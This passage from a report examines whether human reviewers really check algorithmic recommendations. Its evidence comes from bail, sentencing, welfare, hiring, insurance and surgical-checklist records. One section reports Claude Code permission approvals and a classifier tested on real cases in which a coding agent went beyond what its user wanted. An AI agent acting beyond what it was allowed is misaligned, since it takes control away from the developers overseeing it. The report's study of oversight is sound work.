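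Kentucky has scored defendants' risk of misconduct before trial since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 had a maximum score of 24, with seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for prior misdemeanour convictions, among other factors. Judges saw only the resulting label, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. About 90% of cases were low or moderate, yet judges required money bail in roughly two-thirds of those. In June 2011 a new law made judges consider the label and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges still made the final decision.

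The legal scholar Megan Stevenson measured what followed in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Within months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. An evaluation at the end of the first year would have reported a success. (Kentucky changed its scoring formula in July 2013, so the later years don't test exactly the same tool.)

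Even at its peak, the change increased releases less than it reduced the use of money bail. *Roadblock to Reform*, from the American Constitution Society, reports that the share of defendants released before trial, with or without paying, rose only from 63% to 67%. Presumably, many of the defendants whom judges excused from bail would otherwise have paid it. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased. The median judge still overruled the lenient recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

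The 2011 law made several changes at once, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which of them affected judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk label. It uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group because they got no recommendation either before or after the law. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a base of 31%.

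A second comparison looks at defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who scored 13 are much like those who scored 14, but only the first group got the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants just below the cut-off than with those just above it. Some of that gap came from the label, since judges see "moderate" on one side and "high" on the other, and the gap was already 6.5 points before the law. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, on a base of 16%. After allowing for judges who had ignored the labels until the law made them look, Albright estimates that leniency in these borderline cases increased by 30% to 40%.

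The recommendation made judges more lenient even when it gave them no new information. Leniency rose by about 15 points for people facing a misdemeanour charge with no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk. Albright's explanation is that the legislature shares the blame for a release it has recommended. Judges are otherwise exposed to blame when a released defendant commits a crime, because everyone can see that mistake, while nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved.

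Nobody observed the judges' motives directly, but the explanation fits the numbers better than the idea that judges learned something. It would also apply to the recruiter with the red applications, since a red score makes it easier to defend a rejection that was already the safer choice.

When officials may override a recommendation, they can do so more often for some groups than for others. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright's earlier paper on the same law, found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A single statewide override rate would not have shown this difference.

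### Sentencing in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined the effects of risk scores when judges kept the decision. Forecasts of the scores' benefits have often assumed that the algorithm would decide. One simulation suggested that letting an algorithm determine who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population.

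Virginia's legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, so from July 2002 courts across the state scored people with no violent record who were convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or a shorter jail term.

The tick recommending diversion affected sentencing. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one. They could disregard it without writing a justification, which was required only for sentences outside the state's guidelines, because the guidelines allowed both diversion and the ordinary sentence.

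Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's net effect by comparing eligible with ineligible defendants before and after it was introduced. Incarceration and sentence length for nonviolent offenders did not change overall. Judges had become more lenient to low scorers and harsher to high scorers, although the tool's designers meant it only to reduce punishment.

The researchers also found no robust evidence that the reshuffling reduced crime. New felony convictions within three years rose by about one point. Part of the reason is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation.

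Another part of the explanation is that judges had a different goal. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more previous spells in adult prison or jail added only nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If they had followed every recommendation, incarceration of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by four.

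This makes a catch rate hard to calculate, because Virginia's judges and the designers of its score had no agreed right answer against which to count errors. A judge who spares a high-scoring 20-year-old may have made a false override if the purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, but has corrected the tool if young people deserve less punishment.

The state's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the maximum of the recommended range. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protected them if a lenient sentence went wrong. Albright later inferred something similar in Kentucky.

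Virginia also shows that staff may skip a required step. Only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible for the nonviolent score received one. Part of the gap exists because the researchers' definition of eligibility was slightly too broad. But court staff also skipped the form, especially when the prosecutor and defendant had already agreed on a sentence and the form was least likely to change anything.

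Judges appeared to use the score less over the years, as they had in Kentucky. *Judging Risk*, a study of judges' behaviour and attitudes, found that use varied greatly from judge to judge. The state revised its tool for nonviolent offenders in 2013, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed sentences or reoffending.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Both of those studies had to reconstruct a comparison from records, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, created one by running a trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Only for even-numbered cases did the official deciding on bail receive a printout of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for or against cash bail.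 The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

Staff calculated the score in every case, so the researchers could see how often the official's decision differed from the recommendation even when the official had not seen it. The interim data from the first year cover 1,891 defendants.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
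| Official set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Official's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Showing the score reduced disagreement by 5.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 9.5. The overall bail rate barely moved, but the score changed which defendants had to pay. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing that suggests how. The prosecution wanted $300 from a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The official called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured release without payment.

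It is hard to tell whether the changes improved the decisions. Defendants who stay in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so nobody learns whether jailing them was necessary. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the random assignment to work around this problem.

Suppose the two groups have 1,000 defendants each. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If officials release 550 such people in one group and 530 in the other, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on about 20 more people in the second. The researchers can estimate this difference without knowing which defendants received unnecessary bail or how many did in total. They can count mistaken releases directly.

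On this measure, officials made about as many mistakes with the score as without it, and their overrides were no more discerning. Following every recommendation would have been worse, at least for predicting violent crime, mainly because the tool would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. Reviewers who departed from the tool in a quarter of cases therefore made fewer errors than the tool alone would have, as the law intends, but the county would have done as well without the tool. In the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI usually gained something from its advice, but these officials did not.

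A county that considered new crimes much worse than needless detention might still prefer the stricter tool. The results also come from one county and only part of the trial.

A Dane County manager announced in a 2019 memo that officials would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The researchers had planned to follow defendants for two years after randomisation, so nobody could yet know whether the score improved decisions. The score was still in use when the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* described it as optional guidance for court commissioners.

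### What a low override rate can mean

European welfare and justice agencies have reported far less disagreement than these American courts. The lowest rate comes from Poland's job centres, where from 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined the kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), from the digital rights group Panoptykon, reported that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. In Catalonia, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff changed about 3% of results from RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The external audit of VioGén reported a similar rate, 5%, for the Spanish police.

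| Tool | What officials departed from | Share of cases | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Recommendation of no money bail | About 67% (median judge) | Law of 2011; formula changed in 2013 |
| Virginia sentencing | Recommendation of diversion | 56% | Statewide from 2002; revised in 2013 |
| Dane County bail | Either recommendation | 24.5% | Trial 2017–2019; in use in 2024 |
| VioGén, Spain | Risk level | About 5% | From 2007; new version in 2025 |
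| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Risk level | About 3% | From 2009; in use in 2024 |
| Job-centre profiling, Poland | Profile | About 0.6% | 2014–2019 |

The first two rows cover only lenient recommendations, so they aren't override rates for the whole tool. Even so, the rates vary too widely for the quality of the tools to be the likely explanation. The reviewers' jobs may matter more. American judges are senior and disagree with other people's recommendations as part of their work, while a job-centre clerk answers to a manager and has a queue of people to serve.

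A clerk who changes almost nothing may agree with the computer, may disagree but expect trouble for saying so, or may not have thought about the case at all. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, attributed the Polish figure of 0.6% to lack of time, fear of superiors and the belief that the computer was objective. These reasons are plausible, but the figure doesn't measure how much each contributed.

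To test whether staff agree with a computer's recommendations or defer to them, an agency could adapt Dane County's design and have staff decide a random sample of cases before seeing the recommendation. In Dane County, seeing the score removed nearly a fifth of the disagreement with it. Polish clerks disagreed with 0.6% of the profiles they saw. If they would have disagreed with 1% without seeing them, the low rate mostly reflects agreement. If they would have disagreed with 20%, seeing the profiles suppressed nearly all of their disagreement. The published European figures don't include this comparison.

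To separate pressure from inattention, the agency could randomly select half of its offices and stop requiring staff there to justify overrides. If overrides rose in those offices, staff had been holding back their opinions. If nothing changed, the next step would be to examine how long staff spent on each file.

The rules of the tool can also lower the rate of recorded disagreement. Spanish officers could raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high would still have counted as agreeing. In all three European systems, staff also entered at least some of the answers used to calculate the result. Someone who dislikes a result can change an answer to get a different result, and the log then records agreement.

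Stevenson and Doleac checked whether prosecutors or probation officers in Virginia had lowered favoured defendants' scores to get them below the cutoff. If they had, an unusual number of scores would have clustered just below it, or the defendants on either side would have differed in age or record. Stevenson and Doleac found neither pattern. An agency with a low override rate could run the same check on its own data in an afternoon.

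Poland stopped using its profiling system in 2019, a year after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. The Tribunal did so because the government had set out the use of personal data in a regulation instead of a statute, not because clerks were reluctant to override the system.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught some of their tool's mistakes without being told it was making any. When someone phones the county to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016, the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records, that estimates the child's risk of later being removed from home.

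For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the calculation, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), later worked out the correct scores and found that screeners had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is close to a natural experiment in which some cases are seeded with errors. The screeners did not know about the fault and never saw the correct score, so they must have recognized from something else about those cases that the number was off.

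They had heard what the caller said, which gave them information the tool lacked, and they could look through family records themselves. A score of 4 looks odd beside a frightening allegation and a long history of earlier reports. The Polish clerk had much less to compare with the profile, which came from a short interview the clerk had just typed into the same computer. Recruiters have a second source in the applicant's own answers, but the recruiter in the ICO's example didn't open them.

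Allegheny's screeners could also disagree with the score. The county presented it as one consideration among several, and although investigation was the default for the highest scores, a supervisor could approve an exception. Needing that approval makes an override more work, which should discourage overrides under the earlier model of reviewer effort. The effect may be smaller when the supervisor works nearby and expects such conversations.

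The study doesn't give a catch rate that other agencies could apply to their own reviewers. A recalculated score is a better estimate of risk than the original, but it is still an estimate, and screeners may also have been wrong to depart from it. The researchers didn't vary the screeners' information or authority, so any explanation of the screeners' success is an inference from how the office worked. The county has since replaced the faulty version of the model.

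A later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), analysed four years of decisions and found that workers also reduced racial disparities. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated reports about black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to nine points, though their effect on accuracy was less clear. In interviews, workers described considering the whole family's situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. By contrast, the hiring professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had passed on the AI's bias.

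### Approving what a coding agent does

Software developers are now asked to review AI actions many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and by default it asks for permission before actions that might do damage. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

A refusal rate of 7% is slightly higher than the Spanish police's override rate and no easier to interpret. Most requests are probably harmless, and approving harmless requests is correct. But Anthropic's post warned of approval fatigue, in which people who click "yes" all day stop reading what they are agreeing to. The post introduced a product that reduces the number of requests, so the company had a reason to stress the problem.

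That product replaces many of the human approvals with a second AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic tested the model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it caught 83% of them, though the sample is small. The 93% figure does not show how many of those 52 actions a developer clicking through permission requests would have stopped.

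Developers oversee an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with about 5% for new users. An auditor who counted only approvals would therefore conclude that oversight shrank as users gained experience, and would miss the rise in interruptions.

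Experienced users may have learned to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, as Anthropic interprets the figures. They may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt. People who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions also differ from those who try it for a week. Interruptions can come too late. A developer who watches an agent rewrite a file can restore the old version, but stopping the agent after it has deleted a customer database does little good. For such commands, a permission request still has an advantage, provided somebody reads it.

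## What regulators and investigators found behind the records

An override rate shows how often officials disagree with a tool, but it seldom shows what they did before agreeing. Regulators, journalists and courts can sometimes find out, because they see training materials and internal spreadsheets and hear from former employees. They usually investigate because somebody suspects a problem, so the organisations they describe may be worse than average.

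### Recruiters who read only the high scores

The example of the recruiter whose tool scores applicants red, amber or green comes from *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), which draws on evidence the ICO gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed their tools only supported decisions. They generally told hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand, and reasoned that this meant a person made the decision.

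The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show what they did to stop managers from relying too heavily on the scores when a job attracted many applications.

The colour-coded case shows how one hiring round can contain both real and nominal review. The manager reads the green candidates' answers and rejects the red candidates at a glance, so the colour both recommends an outcome and determines whether anyone checks that recommendation. The manager may or may not read amber candidates' answers, so two people with the same score can be treated differently.

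This manager will probably notice while reading the answers if the tool has overrated a weak candidate, but nobody finds out if it has underrated a strong one. A single catch rate for the whole round would hide this difference.

Most applicants to a popular job are in the group that gets no careful review. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If its managers read the 500 highest-scoring applications properly and rejected the rest at a glance, 95% of applicants would get no real review. An auditor who sampled only the files of new employees would still find careful review every time, because all 100 would have come from the top 500.

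The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can compare them with CVs, and then decides. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the standard a high bar for employers with large numbers of applications. It expects many of them to accept instead that their software makes the decisions and to adopt the legal safeguards for automated decisions, which the ICO also allows.

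Applicants might be better off when employers acknowledge that a decision is automated. Employers thought that people were making the decisions, so they had not put in place the legal safeguards for automated ones, and their privacy notices did not explain the logic of the scoring. Rejected applicants therefore got neither a human decision nor those safeguards. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. Many had also not fully assessed whether their results were biased, although a few reviewed them regularly.

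The ICO's evidence has serious limits. The employers volunteered, and those with something to hide had reason not to, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The ICO names no employer or tool and gives no counts behind words such as "most" and "frequently". It studied processes, not outcomes, so it cannot show that any good candidate lost a job through a careless rejection. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. That figure concerns employers who know that no person is involved, not those who wrongly think one is.

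### A second per claim at Cigna

Journalists at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained documents showing that the health insurer Cigna had timed its own doctors' reviews of claims. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PXDX, checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusals in batches.

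Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. At three minutes per claim, the same number would have taken 6,050 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

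More time alone would not have fixed the review, because a doctor looking at only a procedure code and a diagnosis code would have had little more information than the software did. Former employees told the journalists that the doctors did not see patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims did not even include the patient's gender.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.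 The second doctor had evidently considered something about the patient and still repeated the mistake, so short review time was not the only problem.

The speed of the sign-off affected which claims Cigna refused. According to former executives, refusing a claim the ordinary way, with a nurse and a doctor looking at it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many claims were worth about that much, and Cigna often just paid them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or around $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, but it would have lost money on these refusals if each had needed a review costing a few hundred dollars. The review step did change decisions here, in the sense that a cheap version of it made thousands of refusals worthwhile.

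Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's creation, defends it as a cheap way to refuse claims that the company had a right to refuse, including some for care that could harm patients. Cigna may well have had that right for many of the 300,000 claims it refused, but the documents do not show how many refusals were wrong. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody went without care. It also disputed that its doctors refused claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate.

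ProPublica later reported that a committee of the House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents, joining several state and federal regulators. Two Cigna members also brought a class action in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news site, they argued that 1.2 seconds cannot amount to the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify coding.

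### Flags without reasons

Reviewers who have enough time may still lack the information they need to check a decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, software flagged parents' claims as possible fraud, and officials examined those claims without being told why the software had flagged them. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the London campaign group Privacy International, cites the algorithm as one that encoded discrimination. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the wider affair in January 2021.

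An official who receives a flag without a reason can search the whole file for something wrong or assume the flag is justified, but neither checks whether the flag is right. An official who searches long enough may find a missing signature or a late payment in an honest family's file and take it as confirmation. Giving the reasons might not have been enough, since explanations made little difference on average in the laboratory experiments. But an official who could see that a flag depended on something as crude as a parent's nationality would at least have had grounds to object.

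### When only disagreement needs a reason

In its own investigation, Privacy International examined Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which migrants' cases officials at the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, should act on next. After a year of freedom of information requests, the group obtained some of the training materials. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will accept recommendations because it is less work.

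The Home Office's answer appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one of those requests. The ministry insists that IPIC makes no decisions and recommends only which case to consider, not whether to grant or refuse an application. It says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept. A person reviews every recommendation before any Home Office decision that would affect a migrant, according to the ministry, and accepting one has no effect until the official enters the action in another system.

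That last detail weakens Privacy International's case somewhat. If entering the action takes five minutes and writing a reason takes one, rejection is the easier choice. Asking for reasons only for rejections also has a legitimate purpose, because it helps the people who maintain the rules learn where the rules go wrong. Privacy International infers the pressure from the screen's design, not from what officials did.

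As a check, the Home Office takes a random sample of data from a feature or rule each year. This may reveal faults in the tool, but not whether officials would have caught them. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC and let it withhold the remaining details. The ICO was deciding only what the public could see, so its decision does not show how carefully staff carried out their reviews.

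Computer Weekly reports that in August 2025 Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used for electronic monitoring. Privacy International quotes lawyers for affected migrants who have seen files in which officials accepted a recommendation without giving any reasons, as one would expect when the form doesn't ask for them. Without reasons, a migrant who challenges the decision can't tell whether the official thought about the case.

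### Employers who put themselves outside the law

In New York City the records are often missing. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and gender bias each year, publish the results, and post a notice with the job listing. But according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. Employers who make sure that human managers play that role can treat themselves as exempt.

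For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the documents of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The study can't establish that the rest were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its managers play the main role, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. Consumer Reports, a consumer group that took part in the work, adds in *New Research* that an employer may also withhold an audit with an unflattering result.

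Employers who say that managers decide may sincerely believe it. Most of the British employers in the ICO's inquiry did, and the ICO thought many of them were probably wrong. In Britain, a regulator looked at what the managers did, whereas a New York employer that makes the same mistake publishes no audit, posts no notice and is unlikely to hear from an inspector.

The city's inspectors did little to correct such mistakes. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an assessment of the agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of the agency's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of employers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff,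 reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible breaches in a group of 32 companies where the city had found one. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the inspectors caught about 6% of them.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would help with employers who are plainly covered, but would do less about the definition, which lets an employer avoid an audit by giving a manager the leading role, at least on paper.

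### Lawyers who did not follow their own rules

The Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had stricter rules on human review than most laws do. Its lawyers could not use generative AI until they had completed two training modules, and the firm tracked who had done so. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every answer and citation independently.

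On 9 April 2026 the firm nevertheless filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court that misquoted some cases and cited others that an AI tool had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reproduces the letter of apology from Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge. Dietderich told the judge that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that its separate procedure for reviewing citations had also missed the errors. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes dozens of corrections to the motion and related documents, some of which fixed ordinary human mistakes.

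These reviewers had almost everything that the laws on human oversight require. They could delete any citation, they had the training, and a lawyer can look up whether a case exists in a few minutes. The letter does not explain why nobody looked. The urgency of the motion may have contributed, or the people drafting it and the people checking citations may each have relied on the other. The training records could have been perfect even though nobody checked the citations, because they only show who took the course.

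Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. They knew the law, could complain to the judge and had a client who stood to gain from any mistake. Banking supervisors would recognise this as "effective challenge", and Sullivan & Cromwell did not have to arrange it. A rejected job applicant has no such reviewer, because no one on the applicant's side sees the score.

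Opponents also caught the errors in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case that Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes. A senior partner signed a brief with fabricated quotations and blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check. The partner then filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks from the invented passages but still misdescribed the cases. On 13 November 2026 the court sanctioned the partner personally but not the firm, which had a clear policy on AI.

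Edelman's theory predicts something like this, with a court giving an employer credit for a procedure that failed to prevent the harm. In fairness to the judge, a firm cannot supervise every partner's work, and this partner had far more control over the brief than the Detroit detective had over a facial recognition system. The court also called a lawyer's signature "a certification to the tribunal", not a formality. Still, if a clear policy is enough to protect a firm, the firm has good reason to write one and less reason to check whether its partners follow it.

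Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court has made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI. Sullivan & Cromwell already required that of its lawyers, but a court can add a penalty, which gives lawyers who expect one more reason to check their citations.

### How a step fails, and how often

One well-documented case can refute a general claim. The Cigna case shows that a doctor's signature on a refusal does not prove that the doctor considered the patient. Case reports can also reveal causes that an override rate would not, such as a scorecard for speed or a form on which officials must give reasons only when they disagree. They are much less useful for showing how common these problems are.

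For example, Cigna's appeals give only a wide range for the share of refusals that were wrong. The chair of the House committee noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for mostly older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal exposed a wrong refusal and every unappealed refusal was right, about 16% of all refusals were wrong. If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the share was about 80%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which makes 80% too high, but the appeals alone can't narrow the range much further. These figures also come from a different kind of review than PXDX, for which Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

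Court filings have the same problem on a larger scale. A public database held 1,870 cases of AI fabrications in court documents worldwide by 11 August 2026, according to the lawyer's newsletter *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026). The rate depends on how many documents lawyers and litigants filed with AI's help. It would be under 0.2% if they had filed a million, and nearly 4% if they had filed 50,000. The database also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. A rise in the count could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that opponents have learned to check.

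An inspector could estimate how often managers read rejected candidates' answers by choosing files at random instead of waiting for complaints. The ICO could ask an employer for 60 randomly selected red rejections and the system's record of whether anyone had opened the candidate's answers. If nobody had opened any of the 60, the ICO could be about 95% confident that managers had read the answers in fewer than one in 20 of the employer's red rejections. This would take an afternoon per employer if the software records which pages a manager opens. Somebody would still have to read the answers to find out how many of those candidates deserved an interview.

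## Checklists, sign-offs and audits: evidence from surgery, accounting and pollution control

Hospitals, accountants and environmental regulators relied on documented checks long before employers bought AI screening tools. Researchers have had time to compare the paperwork with what staff did and what happened afterwards, and surgery has the most evidence.

### Eight hospitals and a 19-item list

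In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud. The team stops to do this before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. For some items, staff confirm a fact, such as the patient's identity or allergies. For others, they tell each other something, such as their names or how much blood loss the surgeon expects.

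Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% (about 56 patients) to 0.8% (about 32), and the major complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The researchers also tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital, the checklist seemed to work as intended, with correct use of antibiotics rising from 30% to 96% of patients and complications falling from 21.4% to 5.5%. At another, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff performed all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after the study.

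Perhaps the checklist improved teamwork at that hospital in ways the six measures did not capture. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew somebody was collecting data on them (the *Hawthorne effect*). Haynes and colleagues could not rule this out, although the results held whether or not a data collector was in the theatre.

The study compared each hospital only with its own recent past. Every hospital had a local researcher leading the project, support from management and a full-time data collector. Few hospitals would have all of these when a ministry sends them a form. The whole study took less than a year, which was too short to show whether the improvement would last.

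### Ontario's near-perfect records

Researchers were able to study the effect of surgical checklists in ordinary hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where the health ministry required hospitals from July 2010 to publish how often they used one. Hospitals reported using a checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and never less than 98% after that.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted checklists, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, in *Effect of surgical safety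 checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, found no improvement in children either.

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a modest benefit. The 95% interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be a worthwhile improvement.

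Ontario's patients also started at lower risk. About 61% had day surgery, compared with a tenth of those in the 2009 study, and a checklist can't prevent many deaths in procedures such as cataract removal, where few patients die. This explains only part of the difference, though, because the fall in the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital (from 1.71% to 1.58%) was small and not statistically significant either.

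Urbach and colleagues offer two other explanations. The list may do less than the early studies suggested, since those studies had weak designs and hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Or Ontario's staff may not have used the list properly. Nearly all the hospitals ran an educational programme, but the province did not require team training, and hospitals typically relied on a member of their own staff, often a theatre nurse, to judge whether the team had completed the list.

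The surgeon Lucian Leape favoured the second explanation in an editorial published with the study. The Hospitalist ran an excerpt under a headline that summarises his view, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

A year later, Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a better design. They introduced the list to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that chance could explain. The list can evidently reduce harm when a hospital introduces it with care, so Ontario's result is weak evidence against the list itself. It more strongly suggests that hospitals can complete the list 98% of the time without getting the benefit.

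### What the team did and what the nurse recorded

Several researchers have observed operations to compare checklist records with what staff did. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that staff at a children's hospital often skipped individual items, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list. Hospitals in Colorado described the checklist as standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, sent trained observers to ten of them and found from 854 observations that compliance was suboptimal.

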